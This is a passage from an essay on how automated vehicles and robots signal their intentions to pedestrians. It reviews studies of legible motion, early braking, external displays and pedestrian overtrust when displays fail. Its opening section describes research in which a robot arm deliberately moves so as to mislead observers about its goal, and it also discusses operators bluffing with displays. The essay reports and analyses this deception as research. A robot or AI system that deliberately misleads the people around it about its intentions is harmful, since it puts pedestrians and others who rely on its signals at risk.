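A robot that can calculate which goal an observer will infer can also steer her towards the wrong one. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, turned the legibility model round in this way, and Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, extended the work to seven user studies. The robot chooses the path that minimises

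∫ P(true goal | path up to t) dt

With only two goals, this is the same as maximising the probability of the decoy. In the bottle example, a deceptive hand going for green would first swing out to the left, past the red bottle. When half the time had passed, the observer would give green a probability of only 8%. The hand would then have to come all the way back, travelling about 70 cm in total, compared with 58 cm for the honest exaggeration and 50 cm for the straight reach.

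Six volunteers and a professional animator designed deceptive paths by hand. In 67% of cases the volunteers exaggerated the motion towards the decoy goal. Less often, they switched between the goals or kept the motion ambiguous. When 313 people judged computer-generated versions of these three strategies, exaggeration deceived them most.

The misleading motion also worked with a physical robot arm. One viewer reasoned that the first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle". Observers in the model make the same inference, and here it led the viewer to guess the wrong bottle.

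In another study, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle a robot would grab and take it before the robot did. After two honest practice rounds, the robot deceived them. They then rated it a better adversary and trusted it less. Seven thought the deception was intentional. Three of the other five attributed the odd movement to the arm's mechanics, such as a need to stretch out. A split among 12 people is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that a machine could mislead people for some time before they suspected anything.

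The last study repeated the deception six times, with 51 people divided among three strategies. A robot that always exaggerated its movement towards the decoy fooled everyone in the first round but was doing much worse by the sixth. A robot that moved ambiguously fooled about half overall. The most successful robot moved deceptively in the first round and then chose at random between deceptive and legible movement, which produced four deceptive rounds and two legible ones. People mostly kept believing its movement, although believing it every time would have made them right in only two rounds out of six. Six rounds were evidently too few for them to learn that the signal was worthless. Dragan and colleagues expect that with many more rounds people would do no better than chance.

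### A car that brakes early

A car approaching a pedestrian has two possible goals in the model's sense, stopping before the crossing or driving through it. Early braking is a more believable sign of stopping than a lamp because it mainly delays a car that is going to drive through. Such a car loses about 1.1 seconds if it slows from 50 to 30 km/h and then returns to 50, both at a fairly gentle 2 m/s².

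A second of delay is a weak deterrent, though, and an operator seldom wants to lure a pedestrian in front of a moving car. The stronger reason to trust braking is that it makes the encounter safer whatever the car does next. With hard braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 m from 30 km/h, before any delay in reacting. If the controller drops its plan to yield after slowing, it has more room to return to that plan, and a collision would be less severe. In the previous section's crossing example, braking both raises the odds that the car will yield and lowers L, the harm of being wrong, while a display can only raise the odds.

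Keeping up speed is much poorer evidence that a car won't yield. At 50 km/h and 50 m away, a car can still stop comfortably, so a pedestrian learns little from seeing that it hasn't slowed yet. Its speed rules out stopping in time only within about the last 14 m. An operator that wants people to wait could bluff, as with the "I will not yield" display, by having its cars hold their speed and brake late, though this would make the stop jerkier for passengers.

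A car's other movements can also be judged by whether they would be wasted if the car were going to do the opposite. Stopping several metres short of the crossing is good evidence that a car will yield, because a car about to go through gains nothing from it. Creeping forward is weak evidence that a car will go first, because a car that will wait can roll half a metre and lose almost nothing. Creeping also leaves the car less distance in which to stop, which may be why pedestrians in Stanford and San Francisco remembered cars that crept forward or accelerated too early.

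A car's sideways movement is easier to see than its braking but harder to interpret. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is 50 m away and travelling at 50 km/h. After one second of braking at 2 m/s², it looks about 3% narrower to a pedestrian directly ahead than if it hadn't braked. Moving half a metre sideways in that second would shift its image by about ten times that difference in width. But a car that moves towards the centre line may be giving the pedestrian room as it drives past, or it may be avoiding a parked van.

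### Crossing experiments

Pedestrians seem to decide whether to cross based on how the car moves. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2021 virtual-reality experiment in Leeds in which 20 people crossed in front of automated cars. The time gap and whether the car yielded affected their crossing most. People who believed the cars were automated crossed less often, but their stated trust in such cars had no significant effect. The paper also summarises a 2024 Chinese survey in which 589 people watched videos and were more inclined to wait when a vehicle was closer or approached faster. Greater trust in automated vehicles made them more willing to cross. The two results on trust conflict, and I would not favour either, because the Leeds sample was tiny and the Chinese respondents only said what they would do.

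Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026), in *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, sorted virtual crossings in Toronto and Newcastle into styles ranging from risk-accepting to highly cautious. In Toronto, the mix of styles did not differ significantly between sessions with only automated vehicles and sessions with only human drivers. The researchers also warn that people who infer a vehicle's intent from its motion are vulnerable to small changes in safety margins.

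Some experiments can't show whether people trust braking too much, because the car always stops. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a virtual car started braking 35 m from the pedestrian, communicated high or low confidence either explicitly or implicitly, and yielded every time. Keeping the outcome constant made the cues easier to compare, but it also meant that a participant who stepped out because of a misleading cue would have come to no harm.

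Real pedestrians are also unlikely to weigh the consequences of their choices as neatly as the models assume. *Behavioural models explaining and predicting transparent negotiations* (Markkula, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that models of vehicle-pedestrian encounters worked better when they used behavioural game theory, which allows for people's imperfect strategic reasoning. The paper adds that data on encounters with actual automated vehicles were scarce, so much of the project's modelling relied on encounters between humans.

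### Where braking fails as a signal

A slow car has little speed to lose, so its braking gives a pedestrian little to see. At 10 km/h in a car park, it can stop gently in under two metres, and she sees about 1.4 seconds of slowing, right in front of her. At higher speeds, she notices the braking late. After one second of braking, the car in the earlier example looked only 3% narrower than it would have at constant speed, and after two seconds about 15% narrower. In the dark, she may have little more than a pair of headlights to judge by.

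A car that detects a pedestrian late cannot slow down early to signal that it will yield. If its sensors detect her only 20 m away, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake at nearly 5 m/s² to stop in time. At its original speed, the car would reach her in about a second and a half, so she has only that long to tell whether it is making an emergency stop or not yielding at all.

Cars also brake for speed humps, side turnings and other cars. If one in ten of the cars that won't yield brakes early for one of these reasons, braking is no better a signal than the previous section's display with a 10% false rate, which wasn't worth acting on when L was 99. The car's lower speed helps her only if it brings L below about 38. None of this braking is meant to deceive her, so neither fines nor reputation would solve the problem.

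A vehicle that brakes for a pedestrian can still lead her into danger. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) describes a virtual crossing with two lanes. Two vehicles in the near lane, one 5 m behind the other, start to brake when they are 23 m from the pedestrian, and stop for her. They also block her view of a vehicle approaching in the far lane, which may or may not yield. The braking correctly indicates that the near-lane vehicles are stopping, but a pedestrian who takes it as permission to cross the whole road could walk into the path of a vehicle she hasn't seen.

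### Motion that asks a question

Drivers sometimes change speed to find out what someone else will do. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes this behaviour in a model of one car changing lanes in front of another. The driver changing lanes weighs safety, comfort and progress, as in earlier models, along with two quantities from information theory.

They call the first "pride". It measures how much a movement changes the other driver's belief about how determined the first driver is to change lanes. Leaving aside a factor for road conditions, its value is

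1 − exp(−D), where D = Σ (new probability) × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

For the bottles, the straight reach would score about 0.06 at half-time and the exaggerated one 0.34. The deceptive swing to the left would also score 0.34, because the formula measures how far a belief has moved, regardless of whether it has moved towards the truth. A planner that maximised only this score would therefore not favour the exaggerated reach over the deceptive one.

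The second quantity, "inquiry", is how much the driver can expect to learn about the other driver's preferences from the response to a movement. In one recorded case, a driver at about 80 km/h slowed slightly before changing lanes. The model with the two added quantities chose a similar manoeuvre because it would reveal more about whether the other driver would make room. The older model, without them, stayed in its lane and accelerated.

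Li and colleagues fitted both models to lane changes in NGSIM, a dataset of recorded human traffic. They analysed 24 mandatory lane changes, in which the driver had to leave the lane, and 16 discretionary ones. For the mandatory changes, the new model reduced the error in a car's predicted position after three seconds from 1.75 to 1.40 m on the fitting data and from 1.72 to 1.46 m (14.7%) on the test data. For the discretionary changes, it reduced the error on the test data by about 7%.

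The test was easy. The researchers cut each lane change, typically about 15 seconds long, into 50 three-second scenes, then fitted the model to 35 of them and tested it on the other 15. The scenes must overlap heavily, and the test scenes came from the same drivers making the same manoeuvres. The result is evidence that the model describes a driver it has already been fitted to, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what a new driver will do.

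Li and colleagues also tested ten people, two at a time, in two linked driving simulators. Among the less "proud" movements, the calculated value rose with the drivers' ratings of how clearly they had expressed themselves, although this fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers argue that these patterns also apply to automated vehicles, but people drove both cars and neither dataset included pedestrians.

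The average fitted weight on pride was negative, which suggests that drivers tended to avoid the clearest available movement. An automated car that copied them would be harder to interpret than one designed to be legible. If it also copied their habit of probing, it might slow down to see whether a pedestrian steps out, then drive on if she hesitates. She could easily think it had slowed to let her cross.

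### The price of exaggeration

Engineers who want smooth traffic reasonably object that legible motion is by definition less efficient than it could be. A car that brakes early for everyone on the pavement will annoy its passengers and the drivers behind it.

The delay from braking gently can be smaller than it looks. A car travelling at 50 km/h has to start braking 48 m from its stopping point if it slows at 2 m/s², or 24 m if it slows at 4 m/s². The car that brakes harder reaches that point 1.7 seconds sooner, but the gentler car starts braking 1.7 seconds earlier. If a pedestrian steps out one second after the car she faces begins braking, and needs four seconds to clear the lane, the gentler car is still rolling when she is clear and doesn't have to stop. The other car stands still for about a second and a half before she clears the lane, and then has to pull away from rest.

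Early braking brings no saving if the pedestrian doesn't notice or trust it, or if she never intended to cross. It therefore makes most sense when the controller is fairly sure that she wants to cross. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) describes a planner along these lines, which uses a model of the pedestrian to control what the vehicle's motion communicates.

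The robot experiments directly support the other half of the objection, that people can misread exaggerated motion. The most exaggerated path left some observers thinking that the robot was not reaching for either bottle. A car that crawls from 80 m away or stops 15 m short of a crossing could have the same effect. Where robotaxis regularly pull up for passengers, a pedestrian might reasonably conclude that the car has stopped to let someone out and could set off again at any moment.

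## Displays that announce what a vehicle will do

Once a robotaxi has stopped short of a crossing, a pedestrian has no more motion to interpret and may not know whether it is waiting for her or for a passenger. An external display could show her which. Designers have tried LED strips, text, projected zebra crossings, smiles and googly eyes. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classified 70 such concepts. A display's message probably matters more to a pedestrian than its appearance.

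### Intent, detection and advice

Colley and Rukzio (2020), in *A Design Space for External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish eight types of message, including commands, questions and expressions of feeling. For a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, three claims are the most relevant:

| Message | When it is false | What can go wrong while it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "I am yielding" (intent) | The car doesn't stop | The car is yielding to somebody else, or another vehicle comes |
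| "I have seen you" (detection) | The sensors have missed her | The car has detected her and goes first anyway |
| "Walk" (advice) | Anything makes the crossing unsafe | Very little |

Advice is not the best message, despite the result in the last row, because a car controls only itself and can't guarantee that crossing is safe. Suppose a car is right about its own plan 999 times in 1,000, and that at one crossing in 50 a vehicle it hasn't detected comes through the next lane. In 1,000 encounters, "I am yielding" would then be wrong once and "walk" would be wrong about 21 times.

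The message "walk" suggests that the car has already checked the next lane, whereas "I am yielding" leaves the pedestrian to check it herself. If she crosses without looking, the risk is the same under either message. A zebra crossing projected in front of the car could similarly lead people into the next lane when it isn't safe, according to *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024).

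De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, report that human-factors experts and an ISO document on external displays advise against giving pedestrians instructions. They also present the counterargument that pedestrians already obey traffic lights, and that "walk" is unambiguous and safe if the car can establish that the crossing is safe. A car's display offers less protection than a traffic light, though, because the light also signals vehicles in the other lanes to stop.

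"Braking" is a weaker claim than "yielding" because it is also true of a car slowing for a speed hump. A pedestrian therefore learns little from it that she couldn't learn by watching the car, though she may learn it sooner.

A detection message helps people who are unsure whether the car has detected them. De Winter and Dodou describe a virtual-reality study by Epke and colleagues in which participants gestured at a simulated car and it displayed "I SEE YOU" in response. The message let them stop gesturing sooner. Once people had learned to expect such a message, its absence could also warn them. Marker lamps, by contrast, show only that a computer is driving.

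### Experiments with accurate displays

In a virtual-reality experiment by de Clercq and colleagues (2019), participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. Some of the cars stopped and others kept their speed. The displays included the word "WALK", a smile, a front brake light and a moving LED strip. De Winter and Dodou report that with each display, people felt safer when the car was going to stop and less safe when it wasn't. The result for the cars that didn't stop is more reassuring, because a display that merely made people bolder would have made them feel safer in front of those cars too.

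The cars that stopped began to brake 35 m from the participant. The display helped most when it changed at 50 m, before the braking began. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers those 15 m in about 1.1 seconds, so the display would change about 1.1 seconds before the car started to slow.

Lingam's master's thesis, *Effects of External Human Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles' Communicative Interactions* (2021), tested drivers instead of pedestrians. In a driving simulator, 46 people turned right at T-junctions without traffic lights while an automated car approached on the other road. In one condition, a cube on the car's roof showed green if the car would give way and purple if it would go first. In another, signals fixed at the junction showed the same colours, and a third condition had no display. Each driver met ten automated cars per condition, five of which gave way.

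Lingam counted an encounter as critical if the post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the conflict point and the other reaching it, was under three seconds. A smaller proportion of drivers' encounters were critical with the displays than without them. In a statistical model of critical encounters that also accounted for the cars' behaviour and the drivers' attitudes, only the roof display had a significant effect. In a separate model of how long drivers took to cross, neither display had a significant effect.

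The displays changed driving most when the automated car was going first. Drivers who saw purple in that case approached more slowly and reached their hardest braking sooner. The purple signals in the simulator were honest, so drivers had good reason to believe them. The earlier argument that nobody should believe "I will not yield" concerned an operator who gains by bluffing, so this result does not contradict it. The experiment is evidence that the message is useful when true, but it does not show whether an operator would keep it true.

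Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, put 40 people into virtual reality as pedestrians, drivers and cyclists in turn. The automated car either had no display or had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed slowly when the car intended to yield. The researchers didn't explain the band, because they wanted to know whether people would understand it unaided. These are the average ratings and times:

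| | No display | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

The band changed how pedestrians felt but had no significant effect on when they stepped into the road. The cyclists took longer with the band than without it, even though they had right of way, perhaps because the extra signal made them wonder whether there was something to negotiate.

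The car yielded in every scenario, so the experiment can't show whether the band made trust better calibrated or simply higher.

The largest savings in time come from Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, and so does the strongest warning. In their virtual street, 45 people faced two lanes of automated cars travelling at 14 km/h. In every trial the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. The cars had no display, or text about the vehicle ("Braking" or "Driving"), or advice ("Walk" or "Stop"). With no displays at all, people waited 11.7 seconds on average before crossing. With displays, they waited this long:

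| Cars with a display | Text about the vehicle | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Near lane only | 8.9 s | 7.6 s |
| Far lane only | 9.5 s | 9.1 s |
| Both lanes | 15.0 s | 13.6 s |

One lane of displays saved two to four seconds, but adding a second lane of displays lengthened the wait by more than that. Participants' ratings of their mental workload followed the same pattern. Ye and colleagues interpret the longer waits as a sign of overload, which is plausible, but some of the extra time may have been sensible, because a pedestrian who sees "Walk" on one car and "Stop" on another ought to hesitate. They also found that when the two lanes gave different signals, advice led to more misjudgements than text about the vehicle.

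People's answers about hypothetical crossings shift in the same direction as behaviour in the virtual crossings. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a questionnaire in which 153 people, with no car in front of them, said what they would do if they met a fully automated one. With a display on the car, the share who would wait for it to stop fell from 41% to 30%, a drop of 17 people. The share who would cross once sure that it had detected them rose from 22% to 28%, an increase of ten people.

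### The case against displays

Most pedestrians manage without displays. In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore and colleagues (2019) studied how pedestrians reacted to a car that appeared to have no driver. Everyone crossed in front of it, though it gave no explicit signal. Some were surprised, and others didn't notice anything unusual. The researchers argue that the car's motion may be enough in routine encounters. *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019) describes a field study using the Ghostdriver method, in which the car stopped at a crosswalk in real traffic and people crossed with little hesitation.

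These results fit the counts from Leeds, Athens and Munich, where drivers and pedestrians seldom gestured. They show that people can cross without a display when a car stops normally. They are weaker evidence of whether people would have crossed sooner with a display, or of what they would do if a car stopped in an unusual place.

Pedestrians also have to learn what a new symbol means, and their first guesses are often wrong. De Winter and Dodou list studies in which people couldn't tell whether "GO", an arrow or a red lamp was an instruction to them or showed what the car would do. Others mistook light strips for sensors. Cyan is popular because it has no established meaning in traffic, but some shades look green.

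Pedestrians need less teaching to understand words, provided they can read them. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and De Winter (2022), in *Crowdsourced assessment of 227 text-based eHMIs for a crossing scenario*, found that Spanish speakers considered Spanish messages more compelling than English ones. They recommend avoiding some texts because people responded to them slowly or disagreed about them.

Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate how much attention a display gets. Ye and colleagues told participants beforehand to pay attention to any information on the roof, windscreen or sides of the cars, and 35 of their 45 participants were researchers or practitioners in transport. De Winter and Dodou cite a study in real traffic by Cefkin and colleagues, which found that pedestrians often did not notice the light strip on the car, and one by Shutko and colleagues, which found that people did not glance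 at a car more often when it had a display.

A display can only change the behaviour of people who notice it, so the time savings measured in virtual streets are probably larger than a city would see. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) notes that displays shortened crossings by about a second in earlier research, and remarks that one could argue even this doesn't justify the cost.

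The cost argument against these displays is weaker for robotaxis than for private cars. A robotaxi that waits for pedestrians 100 times a day would gain about ten hours a year if a display saved one second each time. That could easily pay for some software on a car that already has a screen. The same one-second saving would be a poor reason to fit a new screen to a private car that meets five pedestrians a day.

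### Slow cars and ambiguous stops

Even if people rely mostly on a vehicle's motion, defenders of displays can point to situations where motion is hard to read. De Winter and Dodou describe an online study by Onkhar and colleagues in which participants pressed a key whenever they thought it was safe to cross in front of a car with a driver. Eye contact from the driver made no difference while the car was far away, and nobody wanted to cross when the car was driving off, with or without eye contact. But when the car was slowing down or waiting, eye contact made participants considerably more willing to cross.

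Pedestrians also look for the driver where cars move slowly. In a car park, Uttley and colleagues found that pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. The driver either stopped or carried on when the pedestrian looked, but was more likely to slow down without quite stopping when the pedestrian didn't. Looking at the driver may therefore help to settle who goes first, which isn't possible when the driver's seat is empty. The eye-contact studies don't show whether a lamp could serve the same purpose.

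Colley and colleagues' experiment with drivers provides better evidence. The drivers arrived at a junction without signs where three vehicles each had to give way to another, so the traffic rules gave nobody priority. The light band led the drivers to enter the junction 1.3 seconds sooner. Barry Brown described similar trouble for self-driving cars at four-way junctions.

A display can also help more once a car has stopped. While a car is braking from 50 km/h, a display can show what it will do a second or so before its motion does. Once the car is standing still, pedestrians have no motion to read, so without a display they may remain uncertain for as long as it is stopped.

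De Winter and Dodou make a bolder argument for displays, citing Habibovic and Davidsson's analysis of 56 crashes at European intersections, in which 36 of the pedestrians and cyclists had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. Some thought the driver had seen them and would adjust. This is weaker evidence for displays than it appears, because a car can only warn a cyclist it has detected, and it should slow down for her anyway. A display could still have helped those who misjudged the timing or didn't expect the car to turn.

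Their reply about learning is more convincing, because unfamiliar movements have to be learned too. Sripada and colleagues showed 1,104 people animations of a car that moved sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. Few understood the movement, and many thought the car was avoiding them or that something had gone wrong. Pedestrians also get used to new displays after several encounters, though de Winter and Dodou wonder whether they would remember under stress what they had learned.

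People say they want displays. Of de Clercq's 28 participants, 23 ranked the car without a display last. In a field study, Forke and colleagues asked 30 people who had encountered an automated shuttle in mixed traffic about its display. Seventeen called such communication necessary, eight helpful but not necessary, and five unnecessary. But only 16 said the display had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

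In the largest trial that de Winter and Dodou describe, 102 vehicles at an airport were fitted with front brake lights for three and a half months. The 197 staff who answered questions reported positive experiences more often than negative ones (3.35 against 1.99 on a scale from 1, never, to 5, very often). Airport staff meet the same vehicles every day and have time to learn a signal, so visitors to a city would probably find it harder to learn. The ratings also don't measure whether the lights made crossing safer.

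Eisele (2025), in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, still calls the need for displays a key point of contention. The case against them is stronger for a single car that brakes normally from 50 km/h, where a display adds about a second. At walking pace, and especially when a car stops for no apparent reason, there is a better case for having a display.

### One sign and several readers

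Streets rarely contain only one car and one pedestrian. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h begins to brake at 2 m/s² for Anna, who is waiting at a crossing 48 m ahead, and shows "yielding" at the same moment. Anna sees the sign, but so do Ben, who is waiting to cross 15 m before the point where the car will stop, and an oncoming cyclist, who wants to turn left across the car's lane 5 m before that point.

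| | Time until the car gets there | Its speed there |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3.1 s | 28 km/h |
| Cyclist | 4.7 s | 16 km/h |
| Anna | 6.9 s | Stopped |

The sign is true, but only Anna can safely rely on it. If Ben steps out when it appears and needs four seconds to clear the lane, the car will reach him before he is clear unless it changes its plan. It can still stop for him by braking at about 3.5 m/s² if it detects his step within a second. The sign has then led him into the car's path, and his safety depends on the car's sensors and brakes.

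The cyclist's mistake is even easier to make, because a car that has slowed to 16 km/h looks very much as if it is giving way to whoever is nearest. A second pedestrian standing just past the crossing could also mistakenly step out as the car pulls away after Anna has crossed.

Experimental evidence suggests that people do make Ben's error. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) summarises a study by Dey and colleagues (2021) that tested four displays in scenarios with two pedestrians. When the yielding message didn't specify whom it was for, participants became more willing to cross even if the car was stopping for the other person.

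Changing the message doesn't help much. If the car had detected both Anna and Ben, "I have seen you" would be true for both, but Ben could easily take it as a promise. "Walk" would be worse, since Ben would be following an instruction meant for Anna. The light band in Colley and colleagues' experiment shines in all directions, which the researchers present as an advantage because every kind of road user can see it. But this also means that nobody can tell whom the signal is for. Their participants didn't have this problem because the car was always yielding to them.

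Some designs try to address people separately. Lingam describes the coloured cube as a directional display, which could give different messages to different road users. That suits a junction, where people approach from different roads. It would do little for Anna and Ben, because if both stand 3 m to the side of the car's path, they are less than two degrees apart as seen from the car when the sign comes on. Another prototype, a disc with eyes and dots, acknowledges several pedestrians or groups at once, but Anna would still have to work out which dot was hers. Augmented-reality glasses could give each person a private message, but only if everyone at the kerb wore them.

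The car could also wait before showing the sign. After 4.7 seconds the car has passed both Ben and the cyclist, so only Anna could still misread the sign. But the display in de Clercq's experiment was most useful when it came on before the car braked, and a late sign would lose that advantage. A line projected onto the road where the car plans to stop might be a better compromise, because Ben could see that the line was past him.

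### What robotaxi companies display

In 2018 companies were trying very different signals. According to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018), Ford had a screen above the windscreen that blinked in various patterns, while Drive.ai, which was testing robotaxis in Dallas, put English text on screens on the sides of its vans. There was no industry standard, so a pedestrian who had learned one company's signals would have had to learn a new set for the next.

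Waymo displays messages on the dome on the roof of its cars. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two messages for crossings. Shifting grey and white rectangles mean the car intends to yield to pedestrians, and a yellow pedestrian symbol means somebody is crossing. According to SPEEDA Edge, the company wants to inform people without seeming to give orders, so the rectangles state the car's intent and do not tell pedestrians to "walk".

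The rectangles are an abstract pattern that a newcomer has to learn, and they don't identify the person the car is yielding to.

The yellow symbol instead tells drivers that the car has stopped for a pedestrian. A driver stuck behind a stationary robotaxi may be tempted to overtake it, so he needs to know if someone is hidden in front of it. If the symbol is wrong, he waits a few seconds unnecessarily, whereas an error in the rectangles may lead a pedestrian to step in front of a moving car.

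Waymo (2023) explains that the dome shows an icon when a rider is getting in or out, to warn others that a door might open. An unnecessary warning here also does little harm, since a cyclist who steers wide of a door that stays shut is barely inconvenienced. TechSpot also mentions audio alerts for emergency responders and signals for rerouting manoeuvres. The audio alerts might have helped in some of the incidents with police and ambulances described earlier, but the car would still need to recognise what an officer wants it to do.

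Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists than human benchmarks, over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. These figures reflect the combined effect of everything about the cars, including their sensors, cautious driving and adherence to speed limits, so they cannot show whether the dome contributed, or how much.

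A company with a large fleet could test the effect of the yielding sign fairly cheaply by switching it off in a random half of its cars. If cars typically wait eight seconds for a pedestrian, with a standard deviation of four, about 1,000 encounters in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a second. Recordings of these encounters could also show whether people who saw the sign stepped out earlier, left themselves smaller margins or crossed when the car was yielding to somebody else. An effect on injuries would take far longer to detect because injuries are much rarer.

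## How an honest signal can mislead

Someone who meets the same robotaxis every morning will probably stop checking whether a car that displays "yielding" is also slowing down, because the display has always been right and checking takes effort. Most experiments used displays that were never wrong, so they can't show what happens when someone who has stopped checking sees a wrong one.

### How trust grows and breaks

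In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, which is relying on a machine for something it can't do well, from disuse, which is rejecting help it could give. According to the summary of their model in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds this. Trust can also be more or less specific. A pedestrian whose trust is specific can stop trusting a car's display and still trust its brakes.

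Overtrust doesn't require a bad display. Suppose a pedestrian starts with no idea how often a display is right and learns only by watching. After n correct displays and k false ones, a standard rule due to Laplace puts the chance that the next one will be correct at

(n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 2)

That gives 90% after eight correct displays in a row and 95% after 18. In the earlier crossing example, where the harm of a collision was set at 99, she should be more than 99% sure before stepping out. That would take 99 correct displays in a row, and most people would feel sure long before then.

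By the same rule, one failure after 18 correct displays should lower her estimate from 95% to about 90%, and it should take another 19 correct displays to bring it back to 95%.

People seem to lose a lot of trust in a machine when it fails, then regain most of it quickly. In a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, operators trusted a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant much less after a fault. Holländer and colleagues cite work by Itoh and colleagues, who found that trust recovers soon after a single malfunction, and that people who experience several isolated malfunctions appear to become less sensitive to them.

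### A light on a car that did not stop

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested what pedestrians do when a display fails after a long run of correct signals. Sixty people each made 50 crossing decisions in a simulator in Leeds, a nine-metre-long room where they could walk around and see their own bodies. An automated car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h towards a single-lane road. In two-thirds of the ordinary trials, it began braking 43 m or 33 m away and stopped for them.

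A thick band of white light pulsed on the car in three-quarters of the trials in which it yielded, and never when it drove on. For half the participants, the band lit up one second before braking began, and for the others, one second after. All participants learned from the consent form that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that an unlit car might or might not yield.

In trials 37 and 50, the band lit up when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept its speed. Each participant had seen 18 correct displays in the main trials before the first failure, and saw six more before the second.

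The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that weren't yielding. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* gives these numbers for the other 53:

| On the road as the car passed | Light before braking | Light after braking began |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 10 of 28 | 9 of 25 |
| Second failure | 0 of 28 | 5 of 25 |

At the first failure, 19 of the 53 were on the road, and the car hit some of them. In the 12 earlier trials when the car drove on with no light showing, only four people had been on the road as it passed. The light clearly led the others to step out. Nearly everyone had first stopped at the edge of the road, and those who were caught started walking as soon as the light came on. Some noticed that the car wasn't slowing and began to step back about two seconds after the light appeared, about one second before the car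 reached them.

Average trust fell to around 2 out of 10 in the failure trials, then partly recovered immediately afterwards. People who were used to the early light reported less trust after the first failure than before it, and both groups entered the road later.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to cause more misuse, because people learned from it to act before the car had visibly slowed. At the first failure the groups performed almost identically, and at the second the early-light group did better. The researchers speculate that this group had learned to wait and check the car's motion, while the others, whose light normally came on late, had little time to learn this.

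Another problem with the comparison is that the second failure, at 38 m, came later than usual for people used to the early light and earlier than usual for people used to the late one. The speeds and distances imply that the early light normally came on when the car was about 46 or 56 m away, and the late light at about 21 or 31 m. People used to the late light therefore saw it on a car further away than any that had lit up before, which may have made the crossing look easier. This makes the second failure weak evidence that early lights are safer.

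The overall figure of about a third also may not apply to a real street, where fewer people would notice the light and most would have no instructions. The experimenters had vouched for the light and had made it brighter after people in pilot tests overlooked an earlier version. A real car might also brake for someone who stepped out. Even half a second after the light appeared, a car braking at 7 m/s² after a further half-second delay would have had room to stop. The simulated car never braked, so the experiment best represents a car whose sensors have also missed the pedestrian.

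### Nine people who waited

Holländer and colleagues got a different result. Eighteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets each met an automated car 12 times. A green figure on the front of the car meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. A waste container blocked the pavement so that participants had to cross, and the researchers put a banknote in the middle of the road as an extra incentive.

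Nine participants saw an incorrect display in the ninth trial. The car showed the hand and stopped, or showed the green figure and drove on. All nine waited, whichever error they saw. In the 207 trials with a correct display, everyone did what the symbol indicated.

Their trust in the display, their confidence in the car and their feeling of safety all dropped sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. Holländer and colleagues take the quick recovery as a possible sign of overtrust. Seven of the nine later said that the car had behaved as they expected, although it had contradicted its own display.

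The larger experiment's evidence of a serious danger deserves more weight than the smaller one's failure to find any. In the smaller experiment, the researchers alternated the two kinds of failure, so only four or five people saw a green figure on a car that didn't stop. If each had the 36% chance of stepping out that Kaleefathullah and colleagues observed, there would still be an 11 to 17% chance that all of them waited. The smaller experiment also used a slower car, at 30 km/h, and a shorter run of correct displays.

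The statistics in the smaller study are also odd. Averaged over all 12 trials, the group that met the failure reported feeling safer than the other group (4.31 against 3.88 out of 5) and more confident in the car (4.01 against 3.56). Holländer and colleagues present these differences as evidence that one malfunction severely damages both feelings, but the differences are in the opposite direction, unless the table's columns are swapped. The test also treated 108 ratings from nine people as if they came from 108 people. The drop in the ninth trial is much better evidence.

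A trust rating given just after a trial may mostly reflect that trial. Someone who has just watched a car stop as signalled can honestly report high trust and still hesitate at the next car. In the Leeds experiment, people's ratings recovered after a failure while they were still slower to enter the road, so the time they take to step out is probably a better measure of what they learned from the failure.

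### Misleading without a lie

The false lights in these experiments imitated a fault, which is one of four ways a machine can mislead people without anyone intending it.

A fault can make a signal false from the moment a person sees it. Suppose a robotaxi stops for a school group, shows "yielding", and then drives off with the sign stuck on. A man at the next crossing sees the sign, but the car's controller never planned to stop for him.

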